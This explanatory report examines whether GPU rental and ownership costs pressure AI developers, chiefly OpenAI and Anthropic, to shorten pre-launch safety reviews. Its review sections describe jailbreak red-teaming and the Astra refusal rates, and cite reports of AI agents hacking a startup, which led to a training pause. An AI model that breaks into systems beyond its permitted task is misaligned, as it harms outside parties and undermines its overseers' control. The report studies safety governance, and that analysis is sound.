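# GPU cluster costs and safety review before AI model launches

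## What happens between training a model and launching it

AI companies train their largest models on clusters of thousands of accelerators working together on one job. Accelerators are chips, usually GPUs, designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies commit to pay for this hardware years ahead, often under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for reserved capacity even if they don't use it. Before releasing a model to the public, a company carries out a safety review, which consists of the tests, safeguards and sign-off it requires before the model moves to its next stage. The company keeps paying for the cluster throughout the review.

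It is reasonable to suspect that cluster costs shorten safety review, since a company with a large fixed bill has a reason to want its models earning money soon. This is hard to confirm, because an executive in a hurry may instead be thinking about a rival's launch, a date promised to customers or the next round of investment. The best evidence would be a document or a witness showing that the person who made the decision weighed the compute bill. Without that, one can at least ask whether a longer review would have left accelerators idle, which depends on what they are doing at each stage.

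### The stages, and what the accelerators do in each

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so the company must dedicate one large block of linked chips to the job for weeks or months. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs for the largest Llama 3 model, according to its 2024 paper. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable breakdown for its models, so the figures for later stages are rough.

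A reinforcement learning (RL) run comes next. The company has the model attempt tasks such as programming problems, scores the results, and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Some of the accelerators run the model to generate the attempts, which is called inference, while others update it. RL runs can now be as large as pretraining. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it wrote that it had run RL at pretraining scale on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, though it did not say how many of them the run used. Developers also use this period to shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes aligning the model to human preferences after pretraining and then red-teaming it, or deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses.

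Safety testing overlaps with RL because a company can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of an unfinished model. Testing consists almost entirely of inference, or running the model, which takes far fewer chips than training. Meta ran its largest Llama 3 model on 16 GPUs, or on 8 after compressing it. A hundred uncompressed copies answering test questions in parallel would therefore use 1,600 GPUs, about a tenth of the number that trained the model. The frontier models of 2026 may well be larger, and tests in which a model works on one task for hours use more computing, but the comparison suggests that testing seldom needs the whole cluster. The company can use the remaining GPUs for its next model. A longer review mostly takes more calendar time, because human experts have to probe the model and study what they find.

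The company then lets its own employees use the model for practical work. This is inference again, and its scale depends on how many employees use the model and how long its tasks run. Risk goes up at this point. OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, to Slack and to the company's code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Safeguards also use accelerators. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the inference computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

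Once a model launches publicly, the number of accelerators it uses depends on demand. A popular model can occupy tens of thousands of them for as long as people keep using it, and the accelerators generate most of their revenue at this stage.

OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next, and it acknowledges that its newer requirements slow releases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. This would put safety review in the middle of training, when the most accelerators are in use.

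### What a safety review consists of

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out in detail how the company rates dangerous capabilities and which safeguards each rating requires. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

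A model can reach one of two ratings in each area. "High" means the model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. "Critical" means it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

The review begins with capability tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment and compares the scores with thresholds set in advance. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, it tests a version that almost never refuses and gives that version the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Where the automated scores leave doubt, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve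 expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI automates the tests partly for speed, and wrote that it needed evaluations suited to more frequent deployments.

If the model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI works out how the harm could come about, chooses safeguards against each route, and tests them, largely by trying to break them. For Astra, the 2026 model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, the company collected jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in this test, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining 8.5% is acceptable once the other layers of protection are in place.

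Under the framework, OpenAI decides when a model warrants outside testing. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced longer engagements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see materials including model checkpoints, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of firms but objected to the limits. He noted that the assessors have no access to Slack and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He considered this well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce's initial assessment six weeks, so work of this depth is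 difficult to fit between the end of training and a launch date unless it begins much earlier.

The public learns about the review from the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier release. If a card is published on launch day, outsiders who spot a gap in it are too late to influence the decision to launch.

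### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's reviewers send two reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The Capabilities Report contains the test results, and the group uses it to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. The Safeguards Report describes how harm could occur, the protections against it and the risk that remains. After reading the Safeguards Report, the group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

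The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, so reviewers cannot get more time simply by taking longer; in the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the chief executive, can delay a release, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, kept this division of roles and cited the same appendix on decision-making.

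OpenAI's rules say it may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The rules make no similar allowance for compute costs. However, the advisory group undertakes to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and its members could discuss the cost of idle hardware as a form of disruption without recording it as a cost.

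### Launch delays and training pauses

A launch delay holds back a finished model, so the training cluster is free for other work and the company mainly loses the revenue the new model would have brought in. A training pause stops the training jobs, so the company has to find other work for the accelerators or leave them idle.

A High rating under OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards against misuse before external deployment, so unfinished safeguards delay the launch. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development, and so pause training, until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

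One safety problem can delay a model's release and parts of its development, as happened with OpenAI's Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, continued with smaller jobs under stricter controls, and restarted a large RL run only on 28 August. Much of a cluster may stay busy during such a pause, so a cost estimate has to start from the particular jobs that stopped. Those jobs can include safety work. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI halted research workloads in which models could run code or reach the internet, and then gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into secured environments, which suggests that the halt had stopped some of that work too. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long the upgrades take, "that's how long people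 are unable to proceed with their workloads."

Comparing how executives respond to training pauses and launch delays partly tests whether compute costs explain the pressure to launch quickly. If executives are worried about idle hardware, they should resist training pauses more than launch delays. If they rush a launch after the cluster has already moved to its next job, rivals or a promised date are more likely reasons. The test is only partial because a company may need the new model's revenue to pay for the cluster, which would give executives a compute-related reason to resist launch delays too.

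### Four questions for each case

The launches and pauses of 2022 to 2026 differ in their details and in how much anyone outside the companies knows about them. The same four questions make them comparable:

1. What did the safety staff ask for?
2. What did the company decide?
3. What pressure do the sources name?
4. Is compute cost part of that pressure?

The last two questions need separate answers because it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." If the allegation is true, it documents commercial pressure. Bonta does not say in the quoted passage that OpenAI needs growth to pay for its accelerators, so a reader would have to infer that.

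The answers to the first two questions determine how strong a finding the evidence supports. Evidence that a company overruled a recommendation supports a stronger finding than evidence that it shortened a review. A claim about length needs a baseline, such as the previous model's review or the time the staff had planned, and companies can shorten a review for harmless reasons. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards beyond those it has already tested, automated tests take less time than laboratory studies, and the reviewers may have been satisfied with the time they had. An overruled recommendation leaves less room for such explanations, because someone received specific advice and the company went ahead despite knowing of the objection.

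OpenAI's internal review is hard to observe from outside. Its framework requires the company to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. The public gets the reasoning behind the deployment decision, with redactions where OpenAI considers them necessary. Reviewers who expect to lose an argument may also drop an objection before it becomes a formal recommendation, particularly when they would be opposing the person who appoints them. The lack of any known case in which reviewers were overruled therefore does not rule out pressure on them.

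## How AI companies pay for tens of thousands of accelerators

The cost of an idle accelerator depends on how the AI company obtained it. Companies can buy accelerators, lease them from a provider that specialises in AI hardware, or rent capacity from a large cloud company, and most big developers do more than one of these. The arrangements differ on paper in who bears the risk of unused hours, but at the scale of a frontier cluster, the AI company usually pays for those hours.

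### Who pays for unused hours

A company that owns its cluster bears the whole cost of unused hours, because the chips lose value and interest on any loan falls due whether or not they are running a job. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, owns its clusters. Musk said in the autumn of 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But an owner can do what it likes with capacity it doesn't need. SpaceX rents out the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Misanthropic and Evil*.

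Specialist providers, known in the industry as neoclouds, buy chips largely with borrowed money and rent them out. Customers who rent on demand pay only for the hours they use, so the provider bears the cost of idle chips. But CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, reported in its March 2025 prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts. These are take-or-pay, meaning customers pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's customers therefore carry nearly all the risk of reserving too much.

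Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out accelerators by the hour. When a small customer switches its machines off, the cloud company has to find another user or absorb the loss. A frontier developer can't count on finding tens of thousands of linked chips free on the day it needs them, so it has to reserve them and pay for the hours they sit idle. Anthropic's contracts with all three companies are mostly take-or-pay and non-cancellable, except after a serious breach that the other side fails to correct. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports these terms from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market flotation.

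Anthropic is also moving closer to ownership. It leases chips itself and has other firms run them in dedicated data centres, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. It has five-year equipment leases for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Under such a lease, Anthropic pays for the chips even when they sit idle, much as if it had bought them, but it doesn't have to pay the full purchase price upfront.

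### A take-or-pay contract, clause by clause

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is a good example because CoreWeave is publicly listed and must tell investors about its largest customers. In March 2025, OpenAI committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to a CoreWeave filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, an unofficial collection. The price per chip is confidential, so some of the figures below come from CoreWeave's general terms and the wider market.

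Accelerators are rented by the accelerator-hour, or one chip for one hour, at a rate that depends on the chip and the length of the contract. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the rent of Nvidia's GB300 at about $4.00 an hour on a six-year fixed-price contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract. The six-year rate is about 40% lower, but the saving over the chip's whole life is much smaller, because one-year prices should fall as newer chips arrive. At $4.00 an hour, reserving 10,000 accelerators would cost about $350 million a year, or $1.75 billion over five years.

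Contracts now typically last five years. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four a year earlier, and a backlog of $66.8 billion in future revenue, up from $15 billion. CoreWeave also began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. A five-year contract that a developer signed when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 would still be running at the end of 2026, several generations of models later.

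CoreWeave's customers typically prepay 15% to 25% of a contract's total value, according to its 2025 prospectus. In the example above, that is between $263 million and $438 million before the customer has used much of the cluster. Terms were stricter in 2026. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported that established suppliers were demanding larger down payments, and Nishball and his co-authors found that the few neoclouds still offering one-year contracts sometimes wanted the entire sum in advance. An advance that large can cover the full cost of the provider's hardware.

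The minimum payment makes the contract take-or-pay. CoreWeave's public descriptions of its committed contracts mention no separate "idle fee", and it doesn't need one because the minimum payment already covers every reserved hour. This matters to anyone looking for evidence that idle hardware influenced a launch decision, because the invoice is the same in a busy month as in a quiet one. An executive who wanted to know what a safety review cost in unused accelerators would have to calculate it separately.

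Customers start paying when the provider delivers. CoreWeave counts a committed contract as future revenue only on the condition that it delivers the service and keeps it available. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 a developer building one of CoreWeave's data centres fell behind schedule. The affected customer agreed to move the delivery dates and extend the contract's end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the deal. A customer therefore starts paying later if the data centre is late, but not if its own model is late.

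A developer cannot easily time its compute orders to suit its safety reviews. Anthropic links its 2026 revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, well before it could have known how a particular model would perform in its tests.

In the natural gas trade, take-or-pay contracts often include a make-up right, which lets a buyer later collect gas it paid for but didn't take. An accelerator-hour is harder to make up because nobody can store it. The provider would have to supply extra chips later, when it has probably promised them to someone else. Subletting the chips is more practical, if the contract allows it. It isn't clear whether OpenAI may sublet what it rents from CoreWeave, though the resale market that appeared in late 2026 suggests that some customers of other providers can.

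A few contracts can be cancelled early. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX capacity through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. After the initial non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, either side can leave with 90 days' written notice, so Anthropic may spend less than the full amount. Cancelling all of it would still cost Anthropic roughly $9 billion in rent during the notice period. SpaceX could also take the chips back when Anthropic needed them, so an AI company that wants the freedom to stop paying may have to accept less certainty about having a cluster.

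### Why lenders insist

A neocloud that wanted to offer its customers more freedom would have trouble with its lenders. Neoclouds typically borrow 70% to 80% of the value of their GPUs, with the chips as collateral. Lenders have little experience of what a used accelerator will sell for in three or four years, and they find it easier to judge whether the customer will pay. Nishball and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis write that, except in a few recent deals, lenders will finance a cluster only if a company with a strong credit rating has agreed to rent it or guaranteed the rent. The usual term is five years.

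The lender's main test is the debt service coverage ratio, which divides the cash a project generates by the interest and principal due in the same period. Lenders want at least 1.3. If $100 million falls due in a year, the cluster must generate $130 million, so its cash can drop by 23% before it misses a payment. If one AI company rented the whole cluster and had the right to stop paying during a safety pause, a three-month pause would remove a quarter of the year's rent while most of the provider's running costs continued, so cash would drop by more than 23%. A lender who finances a cluster on these terms therefore has a very good reason to forbid such a right.

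The customer's credit also determines the interest rate. CoreWeave's ordinary five-year bonds yield about 10%, but the company paid 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion loan supported by a contract with Meta. That is only 0.9 percentage points more than Meta pays on its own debt. In effect, the lenders were lending to Meta and charging a little extra for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to build the cluster. In SemiAnalysis's model, raising a neocloud's cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. The neocloud would need to charge considerably more for a flexible contract to be as well off as before. SemiAnalysis sells data and advice to these lenders, which is a reason for caution about its forecast of over $7 trillion in AI debt by 2029, but its account of the loan terms fits the contracts that CoreWeave and Anthropic have disclosed.

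Nvidia has an interest in loosening this arrangement because it would like to sell chips to more than a handful of very large buyers. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had promised to buy, through April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. By mid-2026 Nvidia was offering similar guarantees, which the industry calls backstops, to other neoclouds.

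Under a typical backstop, Nvidia commits for six years to rent a neocloud's GPUs at prices agreed in advance, and takes a share of any revenue above those prices. In an example from Nishball et al., the guaranteed price in the first year is $3.68 an hour and the neocloud finds customers at $6.75. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it receives $1.23 of the $3.07 difference and the neocloud keeps $5.52 in total. If no customers appear, Nvidia pays the guaranteed price. The neocloud then earns roughly nothing on its investment but can still repay its loan, which is all the lender needs.

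Nvidia's backstop covers capacity that the neocloud has failed to sell. If OpenAI reserves accelerators from CoreWeave and leaves them idle, they count as sold, so OpenAI pays for them and Nvidia owes nothing. The guarantee could help AI companies indirectly, because one of its aims is to make shorter leases available, including leases of under a year. A developer with some short leases could let them lapse before a long training pause, but it would pay more per hour for them, and they were still scarce in July 2026.

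### OpenAI's commitments and its search for money

OpenAI's largest reported contract is with Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, beginning in 2027. Spread evenly, this would be $60 billion a year. OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which relays the Financial Times. An average year of the contract would cost far more than OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026, and 57% of its forecast for 2027. The first bills should be smaller than average, since Oracle has to build the data centres before it can charge for them.

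Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* reports that by December 2025 OpenAI had signed letters of intent for a further 30 gigawatts of capacity at a cost of around $1.4 trillion, against reported revenue of $13 billion that year. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to walk away, and a year later the Financial Times cited critics who questioned how reliable OpenAI's non-binding commitments were. OpenAI can be forced to pay for idle accelerators only under binding commitments, and it hasn't published how much of the total is binding.

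IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* recounts a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. An amended filing in November put Anthropic's total commitments at $900.9 billion, but the 80% share can't be applied to this figure because the two totals have different bases. Anthropic has still bound itself to payments well beyond its present income. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity, while the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year.

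OpenAI needs outside funding to cover the gap between its bills and its revenue, and in late 2026 it was struggling to raise it. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the start of December it had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time to join, according to Sky News Arabia's *OpenAI تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, which cites the Financial Times and its six sources. It had raised about $11 billion of the round by early November. It also postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027. OpenAI could borrow instead, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which puts it at the same disadvantage with lenders as a neocloud without a Meta contract.

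ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI would burn through about $45 billion of cash in 2026, some 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It had burned about $8 billion in 2025. These sums are very large, but they don't show a company about to run out of money. Investors had committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March 2026, more than the two years' expected burn put together, although a commitment isn't necessarily cash in the bank.

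This funding round makes it harder to separate investor pressure from compute pressure at OpenAI. Much of the money OpenAI raises goes to computing, so an executive who wants to release a new model in time to impress investors may also be worrying indirectly about the bill for accelerators. The investors complained about other things, mainly the valuation and Anthropic's November IPO, which had raised money from many of the same funds. None of the reports on the round connects it to the length of a safety review.

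### Renting out spare accelerators

A developer that has reserved more computing capacity than it can use may be able to recover part of the cost by renting out the excess. In early December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to do this. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, which summarises the report, says one well-known startup was reselling capacity even though its main business earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker had expected AI companies to begin renting out their clusters when they weren't training new models, which would include any long training pause.

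How much a developer could recover depends on the rental price, and the evidence on that was mixed. Rents rose steeply for most of 2026, and by autumn they were up 35% since January for Nvidia's H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to the price tracker Ornn. In late November, however, The Information described a "sudden overhang of supply" in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had agreed to leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

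These accounts come from a few people in a market where most deals are private, and the measured declines were smaller. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, a small drop compared with its rise over the year. TechCrunch reported on 3 December that the rental indices of SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn had all stayed relatively stable. According to World Journal's summary, this suggests that the brokers may have been seeing uneven allocation, with some companies holding too many chips and others too few, rather than a general fall in demand. TechCrunch cautioned that the indices draw mostly on neoclouds, while the large cloud companies dominate overall demand for GPUs.

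There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on any one index. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the firm polls neoclouds and buyers, then checks their answers against transactions, including some it helps arrange. Asking prices can also be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A company in a hurry to get rid of chips would probably get less than either figure, and its sale might never appear in an index, so the brokers and the indices could both be right.

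A developer that pays $4.00 an hour for a chip and sublets it for 30% less loses $1.20 an hour instead of the full $4.00, so resale can remove most of the cost of a long idle period. It is likely to help much less during a pause of a few weeks, because the developer has to find a tenant who wants a large cluster for a short time, get the provider's agreement where the contract requires it, and keep the tenant away from its own unreleased models. Futures contracts on GPU rents might eventually let companies fix a resale price in advance, but in November 2026 the exchanges CME and ICE were still waiting for regulators to approve theirs, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

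SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is the largest known case of one AI developer letting another use its accelerators. World Journal supposes that Anthropic got a good price but gives no figure. The deal turned a cluster that SpaceX might have struggled to fill into a major source of income. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic. The deal also left SpaceX exposed to losing that customer. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated on X in November, the contract wouldn't run beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

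Developers that are short of computing power have little reason to sublet it. OpenAI was short in September 2026, and Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" with more demand than it could serve. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool for training, research and customers. If it held back a new model, it could use the accelerators set aside for that model to serve more people with its existing models. It would earn less per unit of output than it might have hoped, because the price of AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge, had fallen by November. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported this fall and said that GPU rents were higher than a year earlier.

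## What a delay costs, worked through with numbers

Suppose an AI company has reserved 100,000 accelerators and its safety reviewers ask for two more weeks before a launch. During those weeks, the company keeps paying the cluster's carrying cost (rent or depreciation, interest, and reserved power). It may also lose work that the accelerators could have been doing, which is their opportunity cost. And it starts selling the new model two weeks late, which costs it revenue and perhaps some customers. Adding up all three would exaggerate the cost of the delay, because the company would have paid the carrying cost anyway.

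### Sunk and avoidable costs

A cost is avoidable if the company can still change it, and sunk if it can't. Under a take-or-pay contract, the rent is sunk. At $4.00 an hour each, roughly the six-year contract price for Nvidia's GB300, 100,000 accelerators cost $134 million for two weeks, whether the company launches on time or waits. The safety review doesn't add to that sum, which the company committed to when it signed the contract.

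The delay can, however, change how much use the company gets out of the accelerators. If they sit idle when they could have been training a model or serving customers, the company loses the value of that work. The market rent is a reasonable first estimate of this value, since another company would pay about that much for the same hours. This rent can be well above or below the contract price. Two idle weeks cost the company $235 million in lost use if the market rent is $7.00, or $67 million if it is $2.00. The company's own bill is $134 million in both cases, and adding it to the lost use would count the same hours twice.

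Costs that are sunk this month may be avoidable over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands, and up to three years to build the largest. xAI was faster, building its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. A company can't shrink its cluster because a review has overrun by two weeks, but if it expects longer reviews in future, it can reserve fewer accelerators next time or plan other work for them.

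### The formula and the price that goes into it

The cost of idle time is a simple product:

cost = accelerators × hourly price × hours × share left idle

At an illustrative $2.50 an hour each, 100,000 fully idle accelerators cost $250,000 an hour, $6 million a day and $84 million over two weeks. The $2.50 rate is slightly below the $2.74 that EconoTimes reported for completed rentals of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, in October 2026. Newer chips cost far more. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, and its price has since fallen to $7.19 on an index run by the startup Liquid Compute, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

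| Hourly price | 50,000 idle for a day | 50,000 idle for two weeks | 100,000 idle for a day | 100,000 idle for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (illustrative) | $3.0 million | $42 million | $6.0 million | $84 million |
| $7.19 (B300, Liquid Compute index) | $8.6 million | $121 million | $17.3 million | $242 million |

The price can change a lot in a year. Liquid Compute put the B300 at $4.55 an hour a year earlier, when leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would have cost $153 million. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, links the recent fall to new US export rules. Data centres in Asia had counted on renting their chips to Chinese companies and are now offering the spare capacity to American buyers. Jain is building an exchange for computing capacity, so he has an interest in people following its price, but his company says it tracks more than 200 data-centre operators.

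The index price is probably too high for this calculation, because tenants for a large cluster are hard to find at short notice and several AI companies pausing at once would push the price down. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US prices that may fit better. They cover interruptible rentals as well as on-demand ones, and a developer that rents out its cluster during a safety review wants to be able to take it back quickly. The prices are also quoted in dollars per million output tokens, which would help a company estimate what its accelerators could earn from inference.

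The hourly price also excludes costs that Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) add in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*: storage, networking, the machines that manage the cluster, technical support, and the time that engineers and accelerators lose to setup, debugging and hardware failures. Support from Amazon's cloud business alone adds 3% to 10% to the bill. The paper finds that, at equal GPU prices, large training jobs cost 5% to 15% less in total at a top-rated provider than at one a grade lower. These sums are significant for the buyer, but they affect the cost of a delay much less than whether the right hourly price is $2.50 or $7.19.

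A company that owns its chips would have underestimated the cost of a delay in 2026 if it had used depreciation instead of market rent. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU model it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if they had declined in a straight line over six years, Asianet Newsable reported. If two idle weeks cost $84 million on the straight-line assumption, the accelerators could have earned between $92 million and $204 million at market rents.

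### From a launch delay to a full standstill

The share left idle affects the result more than the price does. The table below applies the formula to 100,000 accelerators over two weeks in three situations. No company has published its idle share, so the shares used here are assumptions chosen to be plausible. For 50,000 accelerators, the results would be half as large.

| Situation | Share left idle | At $2.50 an hour | At $7.19 an hour |
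|---|---|---|---|
| Launch delay; the cluster starts its next job | 2% | $1.7 million | $4.8 million |
| Training pause; most accelerators move to inference | 20% | $16.8 million | $48 million |
| Full standstill | 100% | $84 million | $242 million |

In the launch delay, the company has finished training and moves 98,000 accelerators to the next model. It keeps the other 2,000 for further testing of the delayed model, somewhat more than the 1,600 needed to run a hundred copies of the largest Llama 3 model. The calculation counts these 2,000 as idle, even though they are running tests, because the company can't use them for anything else. Large providers keep 2% to 6% of their machines in reserve to replace broken ones, according to Nanos and colleagues, so a longer review may take up no more of the cluster than these spares do.

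This result depends on the next job being ready. If the research team needs three more days to prepare it and the 98,000 accelerators sit idle, the cost at $2.50 per accelerator-hour rises from $1.7 million to about $19 million, more than the cost of the training pause in the table. A company worried about the cost of a launch delay should therefore check its own training schedule first.

In the training pause, the company stops its training jobs and moves 80,000 accelerators to inference, where they serve customers. The remaining 20,000 sit idle, perhaps because there isn't enough demand or because they aren't set up for inference. The pause costs four fifths less than a standstill if the transferred accelerators are worth as much in inference as they were in training. If they produce only three quarters of that value, the cost doubles to $34 million at the lower price and $97 million at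 the higher one. Unlike a launch delay, the pause also delays the next model, so part of its cost comes months later as delayed revenue.

Almost all the cost of a pause comes from waiting, because stopping and restarting costs very little by comparison. Nanos and his co-authors put the restart time for a large training job at 10 to 15 minutes, which costs at most $62,500 for 100,000 accelerators at $2.50 each per hour. A crash costs more because the company also loses the training done since the last saved checkpoint, on average half the interval between checkpoints. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour, has spare machines ready and notices the crash at once, a crash with a 15-minute restart loses an average of 45 minutes, or $187,500. A planned pause avoids most of the extra loss because engineers can save the model before they stop.

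A full standstill is the least likely of the three while accelerators are scarce. Daniel Roberts, co-chief executive of the data-centre company IREN, told investors that a leading frontier lab had contracted H100s from it at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Roberts sells computing capacity and has reason to talk up demand, but a developer that pays that much for old chips presumably has work waiting for them. A standstill becomes more plausible when the safety problem also affects inference, for example if a company no longer trusts its models to run code or use the internet anywhere on its systems.

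### What a new model adds to revenue

A company that delays a launch probably loses more in revenue from the new model than it spends on accelerators during the delay, but the lost revenue is easy to overestimate.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year, or $126 million a day. A two-week delay to a new model would cost the company all of its revenue for that period, $1.76 billion, only if it stopped selling everything. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both for all its customers. Anthropic said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that access to all its other models would not be affected, so it could keep charging customers for the older models.

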